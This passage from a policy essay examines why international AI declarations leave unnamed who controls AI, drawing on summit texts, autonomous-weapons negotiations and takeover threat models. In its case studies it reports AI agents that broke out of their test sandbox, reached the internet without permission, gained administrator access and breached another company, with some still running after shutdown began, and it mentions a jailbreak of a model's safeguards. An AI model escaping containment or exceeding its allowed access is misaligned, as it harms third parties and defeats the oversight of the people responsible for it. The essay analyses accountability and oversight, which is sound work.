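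The companies at Seoul and the two presidents in Lima did name a controller, and in each case the signatories gave control to themselves. In the example of the two states, however, the difficulty comes from naming a rival. An agreement that lets every signatory control its own systems should be much easier to reach, although it doesn't help a country without frontier systems.

The table is a poor test of whether countries sign more readily when signing commits them to little, because it includes only one binding text. That text, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, leaves each party to choose who oversees AI. Few countries signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024, as this explanation would predict, but many governments may not have signed because it came from a mainly European organisation.

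Inattention is a better supported explanation than it may seem. Texts that no states negotiated, such as RAND's definition of loss of control, the Ditchley statement and Xi's speeches, also omit the controller. The British draft of the Bletchley Declaration already omitted it two weeks before the summit, so any bargaining that removed it must have happened earlier. The British drafters may have avoided the subject because they anticipated objections, but no public evidence suggests that they did.

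### The Paris and New Delhi summits

France and India co-chaired the summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* covers access to AI, jobs and energy use, and calls for safe and trustworthy AI. It does not promise human control or create legal duties. China, India, Japan and Canada were among the signatories.

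The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The US government gave no detailed public reason, but Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Neither government objected to anything about who should control AI. Britain objected partly because the text was too vague, so vague wording can also discourage governments from signing.

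Also in Paris, about two dozen countries signed a separate declaration on weapons. They promised not to let a weapon operating entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command make life-and-death decisions. This promise was more definite than the summit statement, and fewer countries made it. The United States, China and Russia did not sign.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced a broader agreement. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, and no leading AI power publicly refused. The declaration focuses on spreading the benefits of AI, describes its initiatives as voluntary, and appears to contain no commitment to human control. That same week, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

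The same American administration refused to sign the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one. Both texts were non-binding and neither named a controller, so the omission cannot account for the change. The likelier reason is that the Paris signatories promised to strengthen international governance, while those in New Delhi mainly promised to help AI spread. The idea that governments sign readily when a text barely binds them fits New Delhi well but Paris less well, because two governments refused to sign the Paris text even though it would have placed almost no legal obligations on them. They evidently thought signing would do them some political harm.

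### "Meaningful human control" over weapons

Negotiators on autonomous weapons began arguing about human control long before the first AI summit, and they have left far better records. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, the same year the coalition Stop Killer Robots began its campaign. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

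The word "meaningful" was useful to campaigners because almost nobody would defend meaningless control. It also left much undefined, and researchers made several attempts to define it.

- Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, asked for operators who make informed, conscious decisions, who know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and who have trained on a properly tested weapon.
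- Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.
- A 2020 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Swedish institute SIPRI, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, grouped the means of control into limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates, and supervision by people.

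Horowitz and Scharre's definition mainly concerns the person using the weapon, whereas under the tracing condition, the responsible person could be an engineer who finished work on it years before the attack.

States never agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the parties to the weapons convention agreed in 2019 on the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Later drafts replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". A November 2024 draft has "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* puts "judgement" before "control".

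### Which humans the weapons experts meant

The experts paid close attention to who the human was. In January 2026, the chair of the talks replaced "user" with "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A "user" could include the army that owns a weapon, while "operator" more naturally means the soldier working it. In the later talks, one delegation argued that "the essential question here should be who determines the target", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

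Just before the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, the chair put on record an understanding that systems that attack only a specific group of targets fall outside the definition. In another United Nations transcript, he explains that the group means targets chosen by the personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack". That wording is much more precise than "human" in any of the summit texts. The experts could be this precise because the law of war already places duties on the people who plan and decide upon attacks. The ministers at Seoul had no similar law listing the people responsible for a frontier model.

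The weapons talks come close to a natural experiment. Each state commands its own forces, and no delegation wanted a company or a rival army to control its weapons. If the identity of the controller were the main obstacle to agreement on human control, these talks should have been easy, but they have lasted more than a decade.

Some uncertainty remains even about the operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines the agreed definition, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can kill "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a launcher elsewhere may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Nobody can then be sure in advance what "the system" includes or which soldier is operating it. Earlier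 drafts required components to be "functionally integrated". The chair dropped those words because they "may be understood differently by different delegations", although Sari doubts that the replacement means the same thing.

### "Human judgment and control", or "control and human judgment"

In the last week, the delegations' main dispute over control was about the order of four words. The working draft required "human judgment and control". The chair proposed "control and human judgment", followed by a sentence allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows that the delegations understood the change differently.

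Israel supported it. Its delegate said that the older phrase suggested continuing human control while a weapon operates, whereas people could also exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate. Britain agreed with the new order and called human mechanisms "only one facet" of the controls an army needs. Japan also backed it.

Norway called even the original wording "a major concession". Its delegate wanted people to be able to apply their judgments to the system, including when circumstances change. Pakistan objected that "human" no longer covered "control", which could suggest that "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the experts to link "human" to both nouns. Pakistan also disliked a clause that let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" beforehand that an attack would be lawful. A commander could satisfy the text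 by making that forecast in good faith, even if she could do nothing afterwards.

Suppose an officer switches on an air-defence battery for the night and sets it to shoot down anything fast that approaches from the east. Singapore's delegate pointed out that incoming threats can arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. On Israel's account, the officer exercised judgment when she chose the settings, while Norway's account requires that she still be able to act if she learns at midnight that an airliner will cross the sector. The ICRC took a third position, that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack but not necessarily the weapon itself.

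The final report kept "control and human judgment", and all sides joined the consensus. Turkey had already stated for the record that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A few days later, in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted its "specific forms and methods" left to states. Minutes later, Austria's delegate insisted that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons.

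This is documented constructive ambiguity, because the delegations knew they disagreed, adjusted the wording and put conflicting interpretations on record. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as affirming that "human control and judgment" are necessary, which restores the link that the experts had loosened. That may just be a loose summary, but it matches the reading Human Rights Watch had asked for.

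However, the ambiguity was about how much control people need and when, not about which state or company should have it. The experts also reached agreement partly by cutting text. Human Rights Watch reports that they removed references to design and development, predictability, reliability and ethical considerations from the final version after the United States and Russia insisted on changes. The United States particularly wanted flexibility on human judgment, according to the Reuters report *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* in The Straits Times. The peace organisation WILPF reported that Belgium's delegate had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

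### Votes in New York and consensus in Geneva

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table shows the results in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat and disarmament resolutions begin.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
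| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiate an instrument |

Support hardly changed as the requests became more demanding, which counts against the idea that most states sign only what requires nothing of them. But most supporters have few such weapons to give up. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. By then the requests had become firmer and the American administration had changed, so the votes alone don't show how much each change mattered.

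Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in October 2026 Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus joined the United States in voting no, while China abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted there, thinks China's position is deliberately ambiguous, since Beijing says it will support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe.

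The votes do not measure support for human control either. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* stresses only "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", and a human could have a role without being able to stop an attack.

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week, according to Anews' *Why is the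 world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and would recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. This is ambiguous in a new way, because supporters of a treaty can say that work on one has begun, while opponents can say that they have accepted nothing binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

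Three days later, Guterres spoke to the Security Council about both subjects. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him on the "fundamental principle of human control over the use of force". He called AI more generally a question of power over "who gets to shape, oversee and benefit from AI". He treated human control of weapons as a principle to defend, but control of AI in general as unsettled.

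### Other causes, and what the records would settle

Several things changed along with the wording of these texts. The American government signed the Bletchley declaration under one president and refused to sign the Paris statement under another. At Seoul, China attended the ministers' session but not the leaders' session that set its priorities, which affects any comparison with Bletchley. Officials also borrow phrases from earlier declarations, and the UN repeated its own formula on human oversight almost word for word, so the texts are not independent.

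The most serious problem is that only adopted declarations are available to compare. If a delegation once proposed that national regulators should control frontier models and the others refused, the adopted text would not show it. A comparison of adopted declarations would then understate how much leaving the controller unnamed helped delegations agree.

On the available evidence, governments could agree on most of the AI safety texts because signing committed them to little and because they paid little attention to who would exercise control. Nearly all of these texts are non-binding, and documents that were never negotiated also leave the controller out. It is plausible that governments share a minimum position that someone should control AI, since none has publicly asked for AI that nobody controls, but signatures alone cannot show whether they would still hold that position if a rival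 succeeded. Only in the weapons talks, where states knew they disagreed, is there strong evidence that they accepted the same words while privately reading them differently. Differing private readings may also have played a part in September 2026, when leaders put "direction, oversight and control" in one sentence of their call, but no draft has appeared to show it.

The weapons talks offer an example of better evidence. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists five versions of all or part of the draft between March and September of that year. The chair also explicitly asked delegations in 2025 whether people could control a weapon indirectly, before it selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, so the drafters did not overlook the question.

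For Bletchley, the most useful documents would be the comments that governments sent to London on the October draft. If someone proposed naming developers or national authorities as controllers, and the wording was deleted after an objection, that would show that the omission helped to win agreement. If 28 governments commented and none raised the point, inattention would be the better explanation. Instructions to delegations could help show whether governments signed because the text required nothing of them, since an official who advised a minister to sign for that reason would probably have written it down. Britain normally transfers government records to its National Archives after 20 years, so the Bletchley papers may not become public until the 2040s. Officials can also withhold papers that might damage relations with other states.

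## Does it matter that no controller is named?

Governments gave up very little by signing these texts, so not naming a controller may have done little harm. Equally serious arguments support the views that the omission is harmless and that it is dangerous, but both depend on premises that people rarely state.

### The case for settling it later

A system that nobody can stop would be as bad for a Chinese ministry as for a Californian company or a Kenyan hospital. The argument that it is harmless to leave the controller unnamed relies on this shared interest and has five premises.

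1. Losing control of a very capable AI system would be terrible whoever had been in charge before.
2. The loss might be permanent, whereas people have eventually got rid of most bad rulers.
3. The work of preventing it, such as testing models, isolating them and building off switches, is much the same whoever gives the orders.
4. Insisting on a named controller would delay or prevent agreement between rivals.
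5. States will still be able to settle who governs AI once they have dealt with the danger.

Anyone who accepts all five should want states to rule out loss of control first. States can agree to do this even while they disagree about who should have control.

Rivals do sometimes agree in this way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their statement is good evidence that competitors fear the same outcome, and some evidence that they want the same preventive work.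 It doesn't support the fifth premise, because companies can help develop these tools and still fight over who gets to use them.

Naming a controller could also do harm. Naming states would strengthen a dictator's claim to every laboratory in his country, and naming developers would strengthen companies against elected governments. On this view, leaving the choice to national law at least avoids imposing a bad one on every country.

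### How the omission could do harm

Critics can accept that losing control would be terrible and still object that the declarations name no controller. One objection is that some companies and governments already control these systems, so they already comply with a text that demands human control without saying whose, and they can present their position as something the world agreed to. This argument assumes that the signatories would not have chosen the present distribution of power, which seems safe, since most of them have no frontier AI companies. It also assumes that a declaration is influential enough to make that distribution more respectable, which is less certain for texts that bind nobody. But companies do use the language. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that AI companies must "ensure that their systems always remain under meaningful human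 control", which leaves the companies in charge of ensuring it.

A more alarming objection concerns seizures of power. People who plan a coup need others to carry it out, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because KGB special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. The argument that AI could remove this obstacle has four premises:

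- A small group needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians to take or keep power.
- AI systems could do enough of those people's work.
- The systems would obey whoever controlled them.
- Very few people would control the most capable systems.

If all four premises hold, a president, a general or the head of a company could seize a country with far fewer accomplices. Every AI system involved would remain under human control, and better control would make the takeover easier. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI is attractive to governments partly because well-controlled systems would not challenge authority "based on personal convictions", as human officials can. The third premise is perhaps the weakest, because developers can train models to refuse illegal orders, although a plotter inside the company might be able to undo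 that training.

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. A government funded by taxes on working citizens has a reason to educate them and keep them content. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could fund the government instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

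Competition would drive the change. A firm that kept strict human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions, and a state that relied on human soldiers and administrators would fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that grew rich this way could use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Each model might do exactly what its owner wanted throughout, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

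Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI can replace people in almost all work and that voters and regulators will not stop the process in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted technological progress. That combination is open to doubt, because mass unemployment might bring down governments or lead voters to restrict AI long before people had lost the means to do so. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people would have to resist in the economy, politics and culture at once, because losing influence in one weakens them in the others.

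Gradual disempowerment also complicates the case for naming a controller. A ministry with a legal right to switch off every model could still stop caring what citizens want if it no longer needed their taxes or labour. The argument therefore supports asking whom the controller answers to more than asking who the controller is.

### Whether "later" would be too late

Defenders of leaving the controller unnamed can argue that dictatorships fall, whereas humanity might never regain control from a superior machine. But many past dictatorships fell because soldiers changed sides, workers went on strike or officials stopped cooperating. If AI replaced these people, rule by a small group might last much longer, and this argument would be much weaker.

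The fifth premise is weaker still, because whoever leads in AI when the danger has passed will have the least reason to negotiate about who should govern it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a discouraging precedent. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, prohibited its other members from acquiring the bomb, and left disarmament to later negotiations "in good faith". All five still have nuclear weapons. Defenders can reply that the treaty probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, which is very valuable even if disarmament never follows.

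The two dangers also affect each other. A plotter who uses AI to take power against the wishes of officials and soldiers cannot ask them to check what the AI is doing. He has to trust it with weapons and networks, which would give a model with hidden goals an excellent opportunity to pursue them. Preventing human seizures of power may therefore be part of preventing loss of control to AI. Defenders could reply that this calls for prohibiting certain acts, such as secretly training a model to obey one person, and that states can do this without agreeing on a controller.

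People who agree about the effects of leaving the controller unnamed might still weigh them differently. Suppose a text with no named controller cut the chance of losing control to AI from 10% to 6%, but raised the chance of permanent rule by a small group from 5% to 8%. Because the first risk falls by 4 points and the second rises by 3, someone weighing the two would favor the text unless they thought permanent rule was at least a third worse than losing control. Both effects are probably tiny for a non-binding declaration. The omission would matter much more if states copied the wording into a treaty that governed the use of force or access to models.

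### Who controlled the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out during cybersecurity tests and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was both the developer and the evaluator, since its own staff were running the tests, and it had several chances to stop the agents. The table combines OpenAI's account with the timeline in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

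| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No shutdown |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity inside the research environment | Decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had administrator access to a shared software service | Made repairs, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
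| 19–20 July | A new alert, which led them to the Hugging Face intrusion | Began stopping runs, but found a last version of the model still running on 29 July |

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". Like the critics of the UN panel's brief, Nguyen and colleagues think such language hides the company's own choices, and they see no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled". The timeline mostly supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff made the June decision, so two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, someone was in a position to decide whether to stop the run. But the developer's control was incomplete because it didn't always know where the agents were running. After confirming its involvement, OpenAI took nine more days to find the last active version.

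Naming OpenAI as the controller is still not specific enough. A team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders with authority over the July alert worked in a different part of the company and did not know about the board or understand what it meant. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. No human would then make the decision to stop, and control would lie with whoever had set the conditions for the shutdown.

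Hugging Face used its control of its own servers to catch and contain the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could shut the agents out but could not stop them inside OpenAI. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, those models' safety filters blocked the work, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The companies that had set the filters were controlling their models as they intended, but that control hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack.

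Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the May warning, the June decision and the first July alert, when people at OpenAI had the clearest opportunities to act. OpenAI therefore limited how much outsiders could learn about its control of the agents.

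Several plaintiffs now want courts to decide who is answerable. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an advocacy group sued in September to secure a legal way to tie such harms "back to a responsible human" or company. OpenAI called that case without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). A California law signed in 2025 already stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A court can therefore hold a company responsible even if no employee chose the harmful act.

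California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He dismissed stories of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state's complaint, which no court has tested, alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing and had made 27 public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

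As the complaint shows, saying that OpenAI lost control of *its* agents can support a claim for damages or a penalty, while saying that "humans" lost control makes the same breach sound like a shared misfortune. Defenders of the omission can fairly respond that naming OpenAI in a declaration would not have stopped the runs, because nobody disputed OpenAI's authority to stop them. The failures were in communication and judgment. But a rule requiring a particular person to decide, and to explain the decision, might have led to a different answer on 27 June.

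### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the breach, two human controllers had come into conflict. On 12 June, Anthropic received the export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered only foreigners, including some Anthropic employees, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for all its customers to comply. It presumably could not sort its users by nationality that quickly. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they now need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

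The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), the report described access to Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China might gain access. Anthropic said the evidence it had seen showed a narrow weakness in Fable 5 that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right. Anthropic complied, and access returned after several weeks.

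This resembled the earlier dispute between a company and a government. The government made the decision and Anthropic's staff carried it out, so the state had legal control while the company kept the technical means.

Both sides could claim to be preventing harm, and Anthropic did not deny that governments should have the power to block a model. It wanted that power to come from a statute with a "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" process. It objected to how the controller had acted and to whom the controller was accountable. The Trump administration has also used its leverage over other companies. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities.

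The suspension is hard to reconcile with the argument for settling later who should exercise control. The US government was already deciding who in the world could use a frontier model while most declarations still referred to humans in general. The suspension also shows that naming the state as controller is not enough to protect the people affected, since a state can act quickly and explain very little.

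### How European law assigns responsibility

The EU's AI Act identifies who must provide human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and sell it under their own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

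Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system for their own purposes. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that screens applicants with AI therefore has to choose somebody who can override the software, and the software's provider has to make that possible.

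For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition in a station, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Some policing and border uses are exempt. None of the international declarations specifies how many people must agree.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

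The Council of Europe's convention leaves much more open. The table compares it with the AI Act and the Californian law.

| Rule | Who is responsible? | For what? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Making oversight and interruption possible | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assigning capable people with authority | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
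| AI Act, rules on the most capable general-purpose models | Model providers | Testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | Since August 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Each state that joins | "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | Once in force for that state |
| California's law on AI defences | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI | Harm, even if the AI acted autonomously | Since January 2026 |

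A state that joins the convention must apply its principles to its own public authorities. For private companies, it may either apply them directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. It must also have independent bodies that check compliance, but it chooses them. Two member states could therefore divide powers over the same model between a regulator and a company in very different ways. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. The convention probably wouldn't have covered the Fable and Mythos order, given the reasons behind it.

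### Would such rules work for frontier models?

The AI Act's rules on human overseers would have had little effect on the July breach. They apply to particular high-risk uses, and a general-purpose model falls under them only when somebody builds it into a system for such a use. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. The convention has a similar exclusion, but it doesn't cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and lawyers could argue about whether breaking into another company counts as such interference.

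The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models come closer to naming a controller. The accompanying Code of Practice asks companies to define who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the organisation, which would address the gap between OpenAI's teams. But the code is voluntary, and companies still choose who those people are.

A more basic doubt is whether any overseer could do the job. Manheim and Homewood draw on control theory, which holds that control requires a known system and enough feedback to steer it. Frontier models used for open-ended tasks meet neither condition well. It is unclear whether anyone will ever be able to control them robustly, and some researchers think it is impossible. Nguyen and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board. No employee with a stop button could have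 followed all of those exchanges.

The July events are somewhat encouraging on this point. The staff did not need to follow every message, because they had warnings weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A person could then have stopped the run in time. A rule like Article 26, extended to internal tests, would have required someone with the training to understand the warnings and the authority to act on them.

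An alert and a person on call are still not enough. The Californian complaint alleges that an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before reviewers stepped in. If that is right, the law would also need to set a deadline for stepping in, or require an automatic stop that only a specified person could lift.

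Naming an individual can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how the nearest human operator can be blamed for an automated system that she barely controlled. A junior engineer on night duty would be a convenient person for a company to name. The rule would be fairer if it also made the company prove that she could stop the run without her manager's permission. Senior executives cannot do everything either. Manheim and Homewood cite research which found that a company board cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once.

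Rules for frontier models would also have to cover conflicts between controllers, as the June suspension showed. A statute could let a regulator halt a model immediately on specified grounds, require the regulator to give reasons within days, and let the company appeal while the model stayed off. Secret intelligence would make this harder, though courts in several countries already hear some evidence in private.

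European law reaches American companies mainly through the products they sell in Europe. Their laboratory work before a release falls largely under American law. California is asking for an injunction against OpenAI, so a judge in San Francisco could decide what safeguards the company must use when it tests its models.
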